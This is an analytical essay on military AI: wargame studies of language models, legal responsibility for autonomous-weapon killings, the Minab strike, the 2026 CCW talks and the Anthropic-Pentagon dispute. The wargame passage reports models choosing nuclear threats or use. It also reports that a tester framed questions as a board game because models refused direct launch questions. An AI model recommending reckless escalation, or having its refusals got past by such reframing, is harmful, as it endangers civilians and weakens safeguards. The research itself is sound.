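Some of the gap between the two results arises because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games with deadlines lasted 11 turns on average. If a model chose nuclear use in 2 per cent of its decisions, independently each time, it would do so at least once in about 20 per cent of games of that length. GPT-5.2 did so in all of Payne's games with deadlines. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in design, such as Payne's models having an opponent who fights back and a game to win.

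The list of actions a model can choose from also matters. A model that can only threaten, attack or do nothing may look more warlike than one that can write its own proposal. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with "None of the above" added, and models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. They mostly proposed combining the listed options or attaching conditions, for example diplomacy backed by pressure.

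None of these tests had real stakes. Payne suggests that the norm against nuclear use may rest partly on fear, which the models don't feel. Human players in a wargame aren't in danger either, but they can imagine their own city being destroyed, and they know that colleagues are watching. Touchent also had to present his test as a board game, because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when he asked directly whether to launch. His launch rates therefore describe moves in a game, and a government that asked the same model directly might not get an answer.

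### Weapons, advisers and real crises

The evidence that machines can restrain escalation comes from research on weapons, mainly Lin-Greenberg's wargames, and applies to cases where a drone is shot down. The alarming nuclear results come from language models, which controlled no real weapons. Both sets of findings can be true, since a government could lose a drone, feel little need to retaliate, and still receive a recommendation from a language model to threaten a nuclear strike.

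In Rivera's and Payne's studies, the models acted as leaders and no human could overrule them. Most nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of nuclear decisions, so a model is more likely to advise a leader than to replace one. The studies by Touchent and by Jensen and colleagues asked models for advice, but nobody had to decide whether to follow it. The automation-bias experiments suggest that some people would follow bad advice, though those experiments used pictures of aircraft rather than nuclear crises.

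Models can also give different answers to the same question, which is a problem for advisers. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and something milder in others. If a model has a one in five chance of recommending a nuclear threat each time, an official who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting that answer at least once. An official who already favoured a threat could keep asking until he got that answer, then show it to the president.

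The real cases are mostly evidence about weapons and warning systems. The Global Hawk case fits the idea that governments are less likely to retaliate for the loss of a machine than for the loss of a person. However, the aircraft Iran shot down was remotely operated, so the case is not evidence about weapons that choose their own targets. Petrov's false alarm is the closest case to the danger from AI advisers, because a machine gave a person wrong information about an attack. But the warning system only reported missiles, whereas a language model could also generate arguments for a response.

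A better example of accidental escalation is the strike by two Ukrainian drones on an oil facility in Latvia in May 2026. The drones may have chosen the wrong target themselves. Latvia belongs to NATO, whose members have promised to treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. Latvia supports Ukraine and had good reason to accept that the strike was a mistake, but the same explanation from Russia would have been much harder to believe.

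## Who answers for an unlawful killing

If the drones that struck the Latvian oil facility had killed a night watchman, his family would have struggled to find anyone to blame among the Ukrainian crew, the Russians who may have jammed the drones, and the makers of the software. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a wrongful harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for harm done by machines that learn.

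### Sparrow's argument

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) turned the worry into an argument against autonomous weapons:

1. An army may fight only in ways that leave someone who can justly answer for each death it causes.
2. If a weapon kills through a choice that nobody could predict or control, the candidates are the programmer, the commander and the machine.
3. The programmer can't justly answer for the death, because the machine has gone beyond its original instructions and its buyers knew that it might.
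4. The commander can't, because she neither chose the target nor could have foreseen the choice.
5. The machine can't, because nobody can punish something that doesn't suffer.
6. So armies may not use such weapons.

Sparrow bases the first step on respect for the enemy. He thinks that killing people and leaving nobody to answer for it treats them like vermin. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders can't fully control but are too young to bear full responsibility. He had in mind future machines that learn and reason for themselves, so the argument applies only weakly to a weapon like the Harpy, whose crew knows what will set it off.

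The first step is too strong. A well-made shell can have a faulty fuse that no inspection would have found, fall short and kill a farmer. Nobody is at fault, yet few people would say the army may never fire shells. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that what matters is whether a weapon redistributes the risk of death fairly, and that governments have a duty to regulate how companies design and build it. Sparrow's premise survives in a weaker form, which is that somebody should answer for the decision to run the risk, even if nobody is to blame for a particular death.

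The third step holds only if the programmers are honest about the software's faults. If a company tells the army that its software confuses ambulances with lorries at dusk, much of the responsibility passes to whoever uses it at dusk. Sparrow would accept that the company remains responsible if it hides the test results.

The best reply to Sparrow is that a commander who knows a weapon is unpredictable and launches it anyway is responsible for doing so. Similarly, people would blame a man who released a hungry tiger in a market because he couldn't predict whom it would attack. Sparrow could answer that the commander is then to blame for taking a risk, not for the killing. But most people hold a drunk driver responsible for the death he causes as well as for driving drunk, although he didn't choose his victim.

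The argument is strongest for a weapon with an excellent record that fails once in a way no test had suggested, and weakest for highly unpredictable weapons, which seem the most frightening. A commander who relied on the excellent record did nothing wrong. This leaves a gap in responsibility, but it is much smaller than Sparrow claims and similar to the one left by the faulty fuse.

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), suggest that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This would give a general a strong reason to demand better tests before signing. The arrangement works well for deciding who pays compensation or resigns, but badly for punishment, since volunteering to take the blame doesn't make someone guilty.

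Marcus Schulzke's *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) argues instead that developers, commanders and the civilian leaders above them share responsibility. That describes how armies work much better than a search for one culprit does. But if everyone involved took reasonable care and a civilian still died, sharing responsibility can't make any of them deserve blame or part of the punishment for murder.

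### Criminal guilt

Sparrow's argument is about moral responsibility, or who deserves blame. Criminal responsibility is narrower, because prosecutors have to prove what a particular person intended or knew. State responsibility is about whether a state broke its obligations and owes reparation, which can be true even if no individual is guilty.

Under the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), a war crime normally requires intent and knowledge. The accused must mean to carry out the act, and must either mean to cause the result or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. Two relevant crimes are intentionally attacking civilians or civilian objects, and launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. An officer who honestly mistakes a school for a barracks doesn't intend to attack a civilian object, so she can't be convicted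 of the first crime, even if a more careful officer would have noticed the playground.

Recklessness means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway. ICC judges have ruled that awareness of a risk is generally not enough for a conviction. But in 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal held that a reckless attack on civilians could count as wilful, when it convicted General Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo. An officer who suspects that a building is a school and attacks it without checking could therefore be guilty under the tribunal's rules but not under the ICC's.

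Command responsibility applies only if someone under the commander has committed a crime. She is then liable if she had effective control over that person, knew or should have known about the crime, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. A drone can't commit a crime, and an operator who made an honest mistake hasn't committed one. In those cases, a court would have to judge the commander's own decision to launch by the stricter, ordinary test of intent and knowledge.

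Armies can also discipline people for carelessness without calling it a war crime. After the 2015 attack on the Kunduz hospital, the US military disciplined 16 people, with measures including reprimands and removal from command. It charged nobody with a crime, and the head of US Central Command said the attack wasn't a war crime because it was unintentional.

### War torts

A state must make full reparation when its armed forces break the law of war. Autonomy changes this very little, because a drone that soldiers launch is their state's weapon whoever or whatever picks the target. But reparation requires a breach. If an army took every feasible precaution and made a reasonable mistake, many lawyers would say that it broke no rule and its state owes the victims nothing.

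Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) tries to close this gap by making a state pay when its autonomous weapon commits a serious violation of the law of war, even if nobody acted recklessly or with intent. A tort is a civil wrong that obliges somebody to pay without any criminal conviction. Crootof points out that accident law developed alongside the machines of the Industrial Revolution, and she thinks autonomous weapons call for something similar. Her 2022 article, also called *War Torts*, extends the idea to all civilian harm in war, including harm from lawful attacks.

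A partial precedent is the 1996 settlement in which the United States, without admitting liability, agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655, about $250,000 for each victim. That took more than seven years and a case at the International Court of Justice. A standing compensation scheme could be much faster, because families would only have to show that the weapon caused the death, not explain what its software had done.

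Payments of that size might not make armies more careful. A Tomahawk missile costs several times as much as the average payment, so a rich state could treat compensation as another running cost. Higher payments would help, and a public record of claims would at least show which weapons kept failing. Crootof's proposal is most convincing as a way to help victims, and it doesn't replace criminal trials for people who acted knowingly.

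### A drone hits an ambulance

Suppose a brigade sends an autonomous drone to hunt army lorries along a supply road at dusk. It dives on a marked ambulance and kills a paramedic and two patients. The operator launched it on orders and had no video feed. The commander chose the road, the hour and the target profile. A private company wrote the software. Responsibility for the deaths depends mostly on what the operator, the commander and the company each knew.

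| | Everyone took reasonable care | Commander knew ambulances used the road | Developer hid a known fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Not to blame | Not to blame, unless he knew too | Not to blame |
| Commander | No crime | Reckless, so a conviction depends on the court; the army could discipline her | No crime if she had no reason to doubt the tests |
| Developer | Not to blame | Not to blame if it disclosed the weapon's limits | To blame, perhaps for fraud |
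| State | Perhaps no breach, but a war tort would still pay | Breach, so it owes reparation | Depends on whether its own weapons review should have found the fault |

Different facts could change these answers. If the operator had a video link and an abort button, saw the red cross and did nothing, he might be guilty of a war crime himself. If the commander had meant the drone to hit ambulances, its use would raise no more legal difficulty than the use of a rifle.

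The victims' families would find it hard to sue the developer, at least in the United States. Families of those killed on Flight 655 sued both the US government and companies that helped make the Aegis system. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed their case, *Koohi v. United States*, because American law bars claims arising from combat.

The person with the most influence may not be in the table. Suppose each launch has a 1 per cent chance of hitting a protected vehicle, and a general approves 500 launches. Each commander can honestly expect her own launch to avoid protected vehicles, but the general should expect about five wrongful strikes, and the chance of none is under 1 per cent. A court would struggle to convict him because he intends none of them and doesn't know which launches will go wrong, yet his decision mattered more morally than anyone else's.

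### The moral crumple zone

Institutions may also put too much blame on one person, usually the one nearest the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, where much of the blame went to the pilots rather than to the automation they had come to depend on.

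Something similar happened in Arizona after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Its software had detected her more than five seconds before impact but did not identify her as a pedestrian, and Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors declined to charge the company. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, but she controlled far less of what went wrong than Uber did.

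In the ambulance case, an army could make the operator a crumple zone who absorbs the blame by giving him an abort button and three seconds of blurred video. He would formally have control but could almost never use it. A fair rule would match each person's share of the blame to the time, information and power they had. Under such a rule, more of the blame would usually fall on the senior people who set the pace of work, bought the software or ignored the test results.

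### After Minab

The strike on the Minab school is the most prominent test so far of who answers for a killing in a campaign planned with AI. The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, photos and videos, according to the Times of Israel's *UN mission*. In September 2026 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that the US failure to update its records and confirm the target "went beyond mere negligence", and that US forces struck while aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. The mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

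The mission called the strike the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, a possibility Amnesty International (2026) had raised in March. The finding supports state responsibility better than it supports convicting any individual. Soon after the strike, Human Rights Watch (2026) stressed the duty to verify targets, and checking a recent map was certainly feasible. But a criminal court would also have to prove what a particular person knew. Officials have said that reviewers were highly confident at every stage, which suggests negligence more than recklessness. Prosecutors can't convict either the analyst who spotted the school in 2019 or the officers who approved the strike in 2026 by combining the analyst's knowledge with the officers' authority.

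The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that, according to the mission, the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and failed to verify it adequately. The leaked American account doesn't include this detail. If the mission is right, some of the blame may belong to whoever vouched for the intelligence, as well as to those who kept the old database.

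The US government has rejected the findings without answering them in detail. The State Department said it gave them no credibility, and the White House said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, a newsletter article (Shalev, 2026), reports that the mission wrote to the US government three times and got no reply. Asked in June whether anyone would be held accountable, President Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose" (Military Times, *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing*, 2026). He is probably right, but a lack of intent doesn't rebut the mission's charge of recklessness and has no bearing on whether the United States owes compensation.

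Congress has tried to force the Pentagon to publish its inquiry. WTOP News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) describes a clause in the Senate's defence bill that would limit Hegseth's office to 25 per cent of his travel funds until he hands over unredacted investigations of Minab and several other strikes. The clause has support from both parties and, unlike the House's 30-day deadline, would apply even if the Pentagon kept calling its inquiry unfinished. *US House passes defense authorization bill* (Gungor and Guldogan, 2026) reports that the House passed its own bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, the week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version. According to The Straits Times, negotiators were still working on a joint text in October.

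The families have gone to court in Tehran. Tehran Times' *Tehran court opens hearing into Minab school bombing lawsuit against US* reports that they want material, moral and punitive damages, and that the American government didn't appear. One expert testified that AI can't relieve people of the duty to verify a target. An award would be hard to collect, because Washington is unlikely to recognise it. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet that relays Iran's Press TV, reports in *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026) that an Iranian vice-president claims Iran has also submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries. Any such cases would face serious obstacles, because American courts dismissed the Flight 655 claims and European courts normally give foreign states immunity for what their armed forces do in war.

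Iran is also considering going to the ICC. Neither Iran nor the United States is a member, so Iran would first have to accept the court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory. Doing so could expose Iranian officials to prosecution for the killings of protesters, which the same UN mission called crimes against humanity.

### The machine or the institution

By early December, the Pentagon had announced no disciplinary action over Minab and no payment to any family. It may have disciplined someone privately, but it has acted faster and more openly in earlier cases.

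| Attack | US admission | Discipline | Payment to families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | Same day | Nobody | $61.8 million, in a 1996 settlement |
| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | Within days | 16 people, no criminal charges | Condolence payments of a few thousand dollars each |
| Kabul drone strike, 2021 | After 19 days | Nobody | Condolence payments offered |
| Minab school, 2026 | None formally after nine months | None known | None known |

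The military was reluctant to punish mistakes long before Maven. It disciplined nobody in two of the three older cases, none of which involved AI that proposed targets.

The Army's inquiry into an Iranian drone strike that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on March 1 offers another comparison, because the Army had every reason to find answers for its own dead and no targeting software made that harder. Survivors said that commanders had ignored warnings about the site's poor defences. IBTimes UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait* reports that the inquiry recommended no discipline, but that its task was to establish the facts, not to decide whether anyone had done wrong. The families waited nine months for a heavily redacted report, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait*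 (2026).

Minab doesn't fit Sparrow's argument because no machine made an unpredictable choice. People approved the target, and the missiles apparently hit the building they were aimed at. Investigators traced the old classification, the 2019 note and the missing civilian-harm review, so they can probably also establish who made each decision. The confusion over whether Maven would catch outdated data makes it harder to divide the blame between staff and Palantir, but someone is still to blame. The larger obstacle is that Hegseth, who cut the civilian-harm teams, also runs the department that decides when to publish the findings.

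The July drone strike in Zaporizhzhia comes closer to a true responsibility gap. If the drone flew without an operator, even a willing Russian investigator might not be able to find out why it hit that block of flats, unless the drone's memory survived the crash. Russia would still be responsible as a state, because its forces sent the drone towards a city with no way to call it back.

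## What rules states will accept and whether they could be checked

Russia would already be responsible for the Zaporizhzhia drone under the ordinary law of war. The main question at the CCW's seventh review conference, held in Geneva from November 16 to 21, 2026, was whether Russia and other military powers would also accept rules written for autonomous weapons. Most of the states there wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty, but the conference ended with two more years of drafting ahead and no agreement on whether the result will be binding.

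### Five days in Geneva

The CCW works by adding protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. In September a group of government experts had agreed on the "elements" of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, and the conference had to decide what to turn them into.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a protocol within a year. The United States argued for a non-binding document, which states could revise as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. It also said nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, compares the proposals with the final decision.

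| | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal that most states backed | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted | An instrument whose legal nature is open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument halfway through the week (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), and a Reuters report put the number at about 100 (The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*, 2026). Reuters named the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. The positions of some other governments are unclear. *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, Antena 3's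 Romanian summary of a Guardian article, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among those that preferred a non-binding agreement, but it also reports that European and NATO states, along with China and Iran, supported a new protocol or were open to one.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the conference never adopted one. The most detailed account of what followed is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). He works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, so his view of people's motives is partisan, but the changes in wording he describes fit the final text.

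By Thursday evening, delegates had added "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday the wording changed to "framework protocol". Nobody seemed able to explain the term, since the CCW is already a framework for protocols. Overnight the wording changed back to "protocol", then to an instrument with binding and non-binding parts that states would presume to be a protocol, before the presumption was dropped. At about two in the morning the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind.

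Under the consensus rule, any of the 128 parties can block a decision, which gives the most power to the governments that mind failure least. They can hold out, while those that want an agreement have to keep offering concessions. On the last day, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that leaving with nothing would be terrible. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith while the Americans looked for wording everyone could accept. Even so, the United States came away with its ten days a year and no commitment to binding rules.

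### Progress or delay

Under the new mandate, the experts must write an instrument "without prejudging its nature" that sets out how the law of war applies to these weapons and how states should carry it out. They must also consider whether the law needs to develop further, and recommend in 2028 whether states should adopt the text as a binding protocol. They will next meet from March 1 to 5, 2027. Some news reports, including ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), described the mandate as opening formal negotiations, but the conference had removed that phrase during overnight talks.

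Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open, according to A News. Her view has some merit. Under the previous mandate, reproduced by the UN (2025), the experts only had to "consider and formulate" a set of elements. Now they have to write the instrument itself, and they can't put off the question of its legal force indefinitely.

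The Red Cross called the mandate a missed opportunity. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained, in WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, that states had agreed just to talk "for the 14th year". The stronger objection is that the experts must also adopt their 2028 report by consensus, so Russia or the United States can still block a recommendation for a protocol. The conference changed the experts' task, but states have the same reasons for refusing. The most useful result may be a finished draft that other states could take to a forum without a veto.

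### Ways around the veto

The UN General Assembly decides by majority. On October 29, 2026, its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China abstained, 日本時事新聞 reports. Support was almost the same a year earlier, when the General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 votes to 6 with 7 abstentions, but that resolution asked the parties only to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

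The resolution doesn't bind any state, including the 163 that voted for it. The vote also overstates support for a treaty, because a state can vote to negotiate "an instrument" and still want it to be voluntary. The number of states that asked for binding rules in Geneva, about 98, is a better measure of that support.

Those states could use a little-known procedure in the CCW. Stop Killer Robots (2026) explains that under Article 8, any party can propose a protocol, and if a majority of the parties (at least 65) agree, the UN Secretary-General must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. Even if 33 of the 98 states turned out not to be parties or changed their minds, the remaining 65 would be enough. But the article has no clear voting rule for adopting the protocol, and opponents would surely insist on consensus again, so these states could start a negotiation over Russia's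 objection and still be unable to finish it.

A treaty made outside the CCW avoids this. In 1996 the CCW's parties could agree only on modest limits for landmines, so Canada invited willing states to write a ban, and 122 of them signed it 14 months later. A similar process produced the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. The General Assembly can also start or finish a treaty by vote. In 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, the Assembly adopted the text by majority.

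Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, which would probably include none of the main producers. The Japanese site argues that it would therefore restrict Japan's weapons but not its neighbours'. This is a serious objection for a country in Japan's position, but it matters less for a state that doesn't plan to build the weapons and mainly wants to make them harder to buy or more shameful to use. The objection also assumes that the alternative is a treaty that includes Russia and the United States, and the November talks gave little reason to expect one.

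### What the voluntary texts ask for

The United States prefers texts like its own *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which it launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. Those states say they will review weapons for legality, train the people who use them, test the systems throughout their service, and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. Nobody checks whether they do, and a state can stop following the declaration without formally withdrawing. The first version included a promise of human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that promise from the version that states endorsed.

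The third global summit on military AI, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, showed that even voluntary texts can lose support. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 endorsed a list of 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and clear chains of command, but the United States and China did not. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed the text of the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024.

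The narrowest of these commitments, and the one with the most important backers, came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was one sentence in the accounts of their meeting, with no definition, inspection or penalty, and it wouldn't stop either country from using AI to detect an attack or advise on the response. Both governments could agree to it because neither wanted to let AI make that decision anyway. The United States said in Geneva that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that same week, according to Antena 3, but no agreement has followed.

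### One drone, two programs

Even if states agreed that a person must approve every attack in an inhabited area, compliance could be hard to check. Two brigades might own the same model of drone, with the same camera, chip and radio. On finding a howitzer, one brigade's drone sends a picture to an operator and waits, while the other's attacks without approval. The only difference may be one setting, which a technician can change in seconds.

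Neither an inspector nor a witness on the ground can see that difference from outside. A drone with no antenna or fibre-optic cable can't have been under an operator's control in flight, which is roughly how Ukrainian commanders reasoned about the wreck in Zaporizhzhia. But an antenna doesn't prove that an operator was in control, since an autonomous drone can carry one too.

The GGE on LAWS draft classifies weapons by what they can do, so both brigades' drones would count as autonomous. Capability is easier to check than whether the operator really approved a strike, but it only establishes that the rules apply. Determining whether the second brigade broke them still requires finding out what happened on the day.

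| Check | What it could show | What it would miss | What an enemy could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack logs | Who approved a strike, and how quickly | Unlogged attacks and faked approvals | How and where units operate |
| Test records | How often the software mistakes civilians for targets | Later updates, and places unlike the test site | Which disguises work |
| Declared limits | Visible breaches, such as wreckage outside a permitted zone | Whether a person approved an attack inside the zone | Where and when forces are safe |
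| Inspections | What software was loaded that day | Changes made after the visit, and hidden stocks | Sensors, radio frequencies and stock levels |

Logs are the most promising way to check compliance, partly because a state wouldn't have to publish them. For each attack, the army would store the sensor image, the software version, the target profile and the time of any approval in a file. It would then give a neutral body the file's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if the file is altered. The code reveals nothing about the attack, but if investigators later ask for the file, they can use the code to tell whether the army has changed it.

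Investigators could check a random sample of the files instead of reading them all. If 20 of 1,000 logged attacks had no human approval, they would have nearly two chances in three of finding at least one by opening 50 files, and a 96 per cent chance by opening 150. But if the army never logged those 20 attacks, even opening every file would not reveal them. Investigators would need an independent count, for example of munitions. An army that received 1,200 munitions, logged 1,000 launches and has 150 left would have to explain what happened to the other 50.

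Autonomy is most useful when jamming has cut the radio link, but a loitering munition that has lost its link can't transmit its record before it explodes. The launch station could at least record which software and limits the crew had loaded. That would show whether the weapon could attack without human approval, but not what its sensors detected in its last seconds. A script that automatically sent "approved" after two seconds would also leave much the same log entry as an officer approving in a hurry.

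Test records carry the worst trade-off between openness and security because outsiders most need to know where the software fails, and an enemy could use the same information to disguise its vehicles. A neutral laboratory might test the weapon and publish only whether it passed, but governments have shown little interest in this. Before the experts finished in September, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged them to keep a provision that autonomous weapons be traceable and explainable, but the adopted text lacks it. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey then stated for the record that the conference's final report should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data.

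An enemy can exploit declared limits. If a navy announces that its munitions search for at most an hour, the other side can hide for an hour. If an army promises never to use them near houses, the enemy will move its howitzers closer to houses. Limits that confine the weapons to places with no civilians, such as open sea, are harder to exploit and easier to check by satellite.

Inspections work better for warships and large aircraft, which a state can't easily hide, than for small drones, which Ukraine alone buys by the million and workshops can assemble from commercial parts. In wartime, the enemy can also inspect weapons by collecting their wreckage. Investigators learned from the Zaporizhzhia drone what kinds of object its software could recognise. Because this needs nobody's consent, it deters false claims that wreckage could disprove, except where the maker has encrypted the memory or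 the memory has burned.

Investigators who can read a weapon's memory could still misjudge whether it breaks a ban on target profiles for people. Finding software that recognises people would not prove a violation, because a well-designed munition needs the same ability to break off an attack when someone approaches the target. Investigators would have to establish what the weapon does after it detects a person.

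A treaty on autonomous weapons could still be useful without routine inspections. The duty not to attack civilians has none either, and armies follow it to varying degrees because of training, discipline and fear of retaliation. An uninspected treaty is most at risk when states can gain an advantage by cheating. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which has no inspection system, and then ran an enormous secret programme. A state that suspected a rival of secretly developing banned autonomous weapons might stop complying, even without proof.

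### Why the laser ban held

In 1995 the CCW's parties adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. By May 2026 the protocol had 111 parties, including all the major military powers. It has no inspectors, yet no state is known to have blinded soldiers with such weapons on any scale.

Armies gave up little by complying with the ban on blinding laser weapons. It covers weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, but allows lasers for measuring distance, guiding bombs, damaging sensors or dazzling people temporarily. Armies had many other ways to stop a soldier from fighting. A breach would also produce living victims whose injuries doctors could document.

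Its weak point is the distinction between dazzling and blinding, because a laser that is harmless at a kilometre may damage an eye at close range. In 2018 the United States complained that lasers from around a Chinese base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two American airmen. China denied this, and the dispute did not lead to an inspection.

Like this ban, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would forbid a use that many officers find repugnant and leave related technology alone. A ban on all weapons that select their own targets would be different, because some armies already depend on them. A victim's body also wouldn't show whether a person or a machine had chosen him as a target.

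### Where the mine ban weakened

The landmine treaty is a better test, because mines were in wide use and armies valued them. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines and report every year on what remains. Officials can count mines and blow them up in front of witnesses, and campaigners could show the public thousands of people who had lost legs to mines long after a war. The United States never joined, but for about three decades it hardly used anti-personnel mines, which suggests that a treaty can influence states outside it.

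The treaty also makes a distinction much like the one between the two brigades. A Claymore, a small mine that fires steel balls in one direction, is lawful under the treaty if a soldier sets it off by hand and banned if a tripwire does. States accepted this rule even though an observer who finds a Claymore in storage can't be certain how its owner will use it. This is the best precedent for regulating a drone by how it attacks, although an army would gain much less by secretly fitting tripwires than by removing the operator from thousands of drones.

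The ban on anti-personnel mines weakened when members came to fear invasion. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left between December 2025 and February 2026, all citing the threat from Russia, which never joined. They only had to give six months' notice. A member already at war can't complete its withdrawal until the war ends, so Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, which the treaty doesn't provide for. The United States had sent Ukraine such mines in late 2024.

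These were rich democracies that had kept the rule for years and gave it up when a neighbour not bound by it became dangerous. They would face the same pressure to leave a treaty on autonomous weapons, and could field the banned weapons sooner after leaving. Poland has to build or buy new mines, whereas an army that already had suitable drones might need only new software.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

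A company that supplies the software can also limit its use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and allowed most military uses, but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth gave the company a few days to accept "all lawful" uses or lose the work.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, and that supplying them for that purpose would endanger soldiers and civilians. But he thought autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, and offered to help the Pentagon with research on making them more reliable.

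The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in using AI for weapons without human involvement. It objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. Officials later argued in court that a supplier with such views might alter or disable its software during a war. Anthropic answered that it could not do so once its model was running on the military's classified networks.

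Each side has a good argument. Voters can remove a government but not the board of an AI company, so it would be strange to leave the rules of war to contracts. But a manufacturer that thinks its product will fail in some use ought to say so, and can reasonably decline to sell it for that use. If the Pentagon really had no plans for such weapons, the clause would hardly have restricted it for the time being, so the dispute was mostly about who decides later.

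On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California blocked the measures before her, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington, hearing a separate challenge, declined to suspend a supply-chain designation while it considered the case. Anthropic was then shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work for other agencies, and neither case had a final ruling.

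The dispute also shows how easily a customer can get around one supplier. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order and said its models would not direct autonomous weapons. But the contract language it published ruled this out only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes that policy, and its current directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than human control.

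Anthropic's limit was also narrow. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven had used Claude to help propose and rank targets in Iran. The company's terms allowed this use because people approved the strikes.
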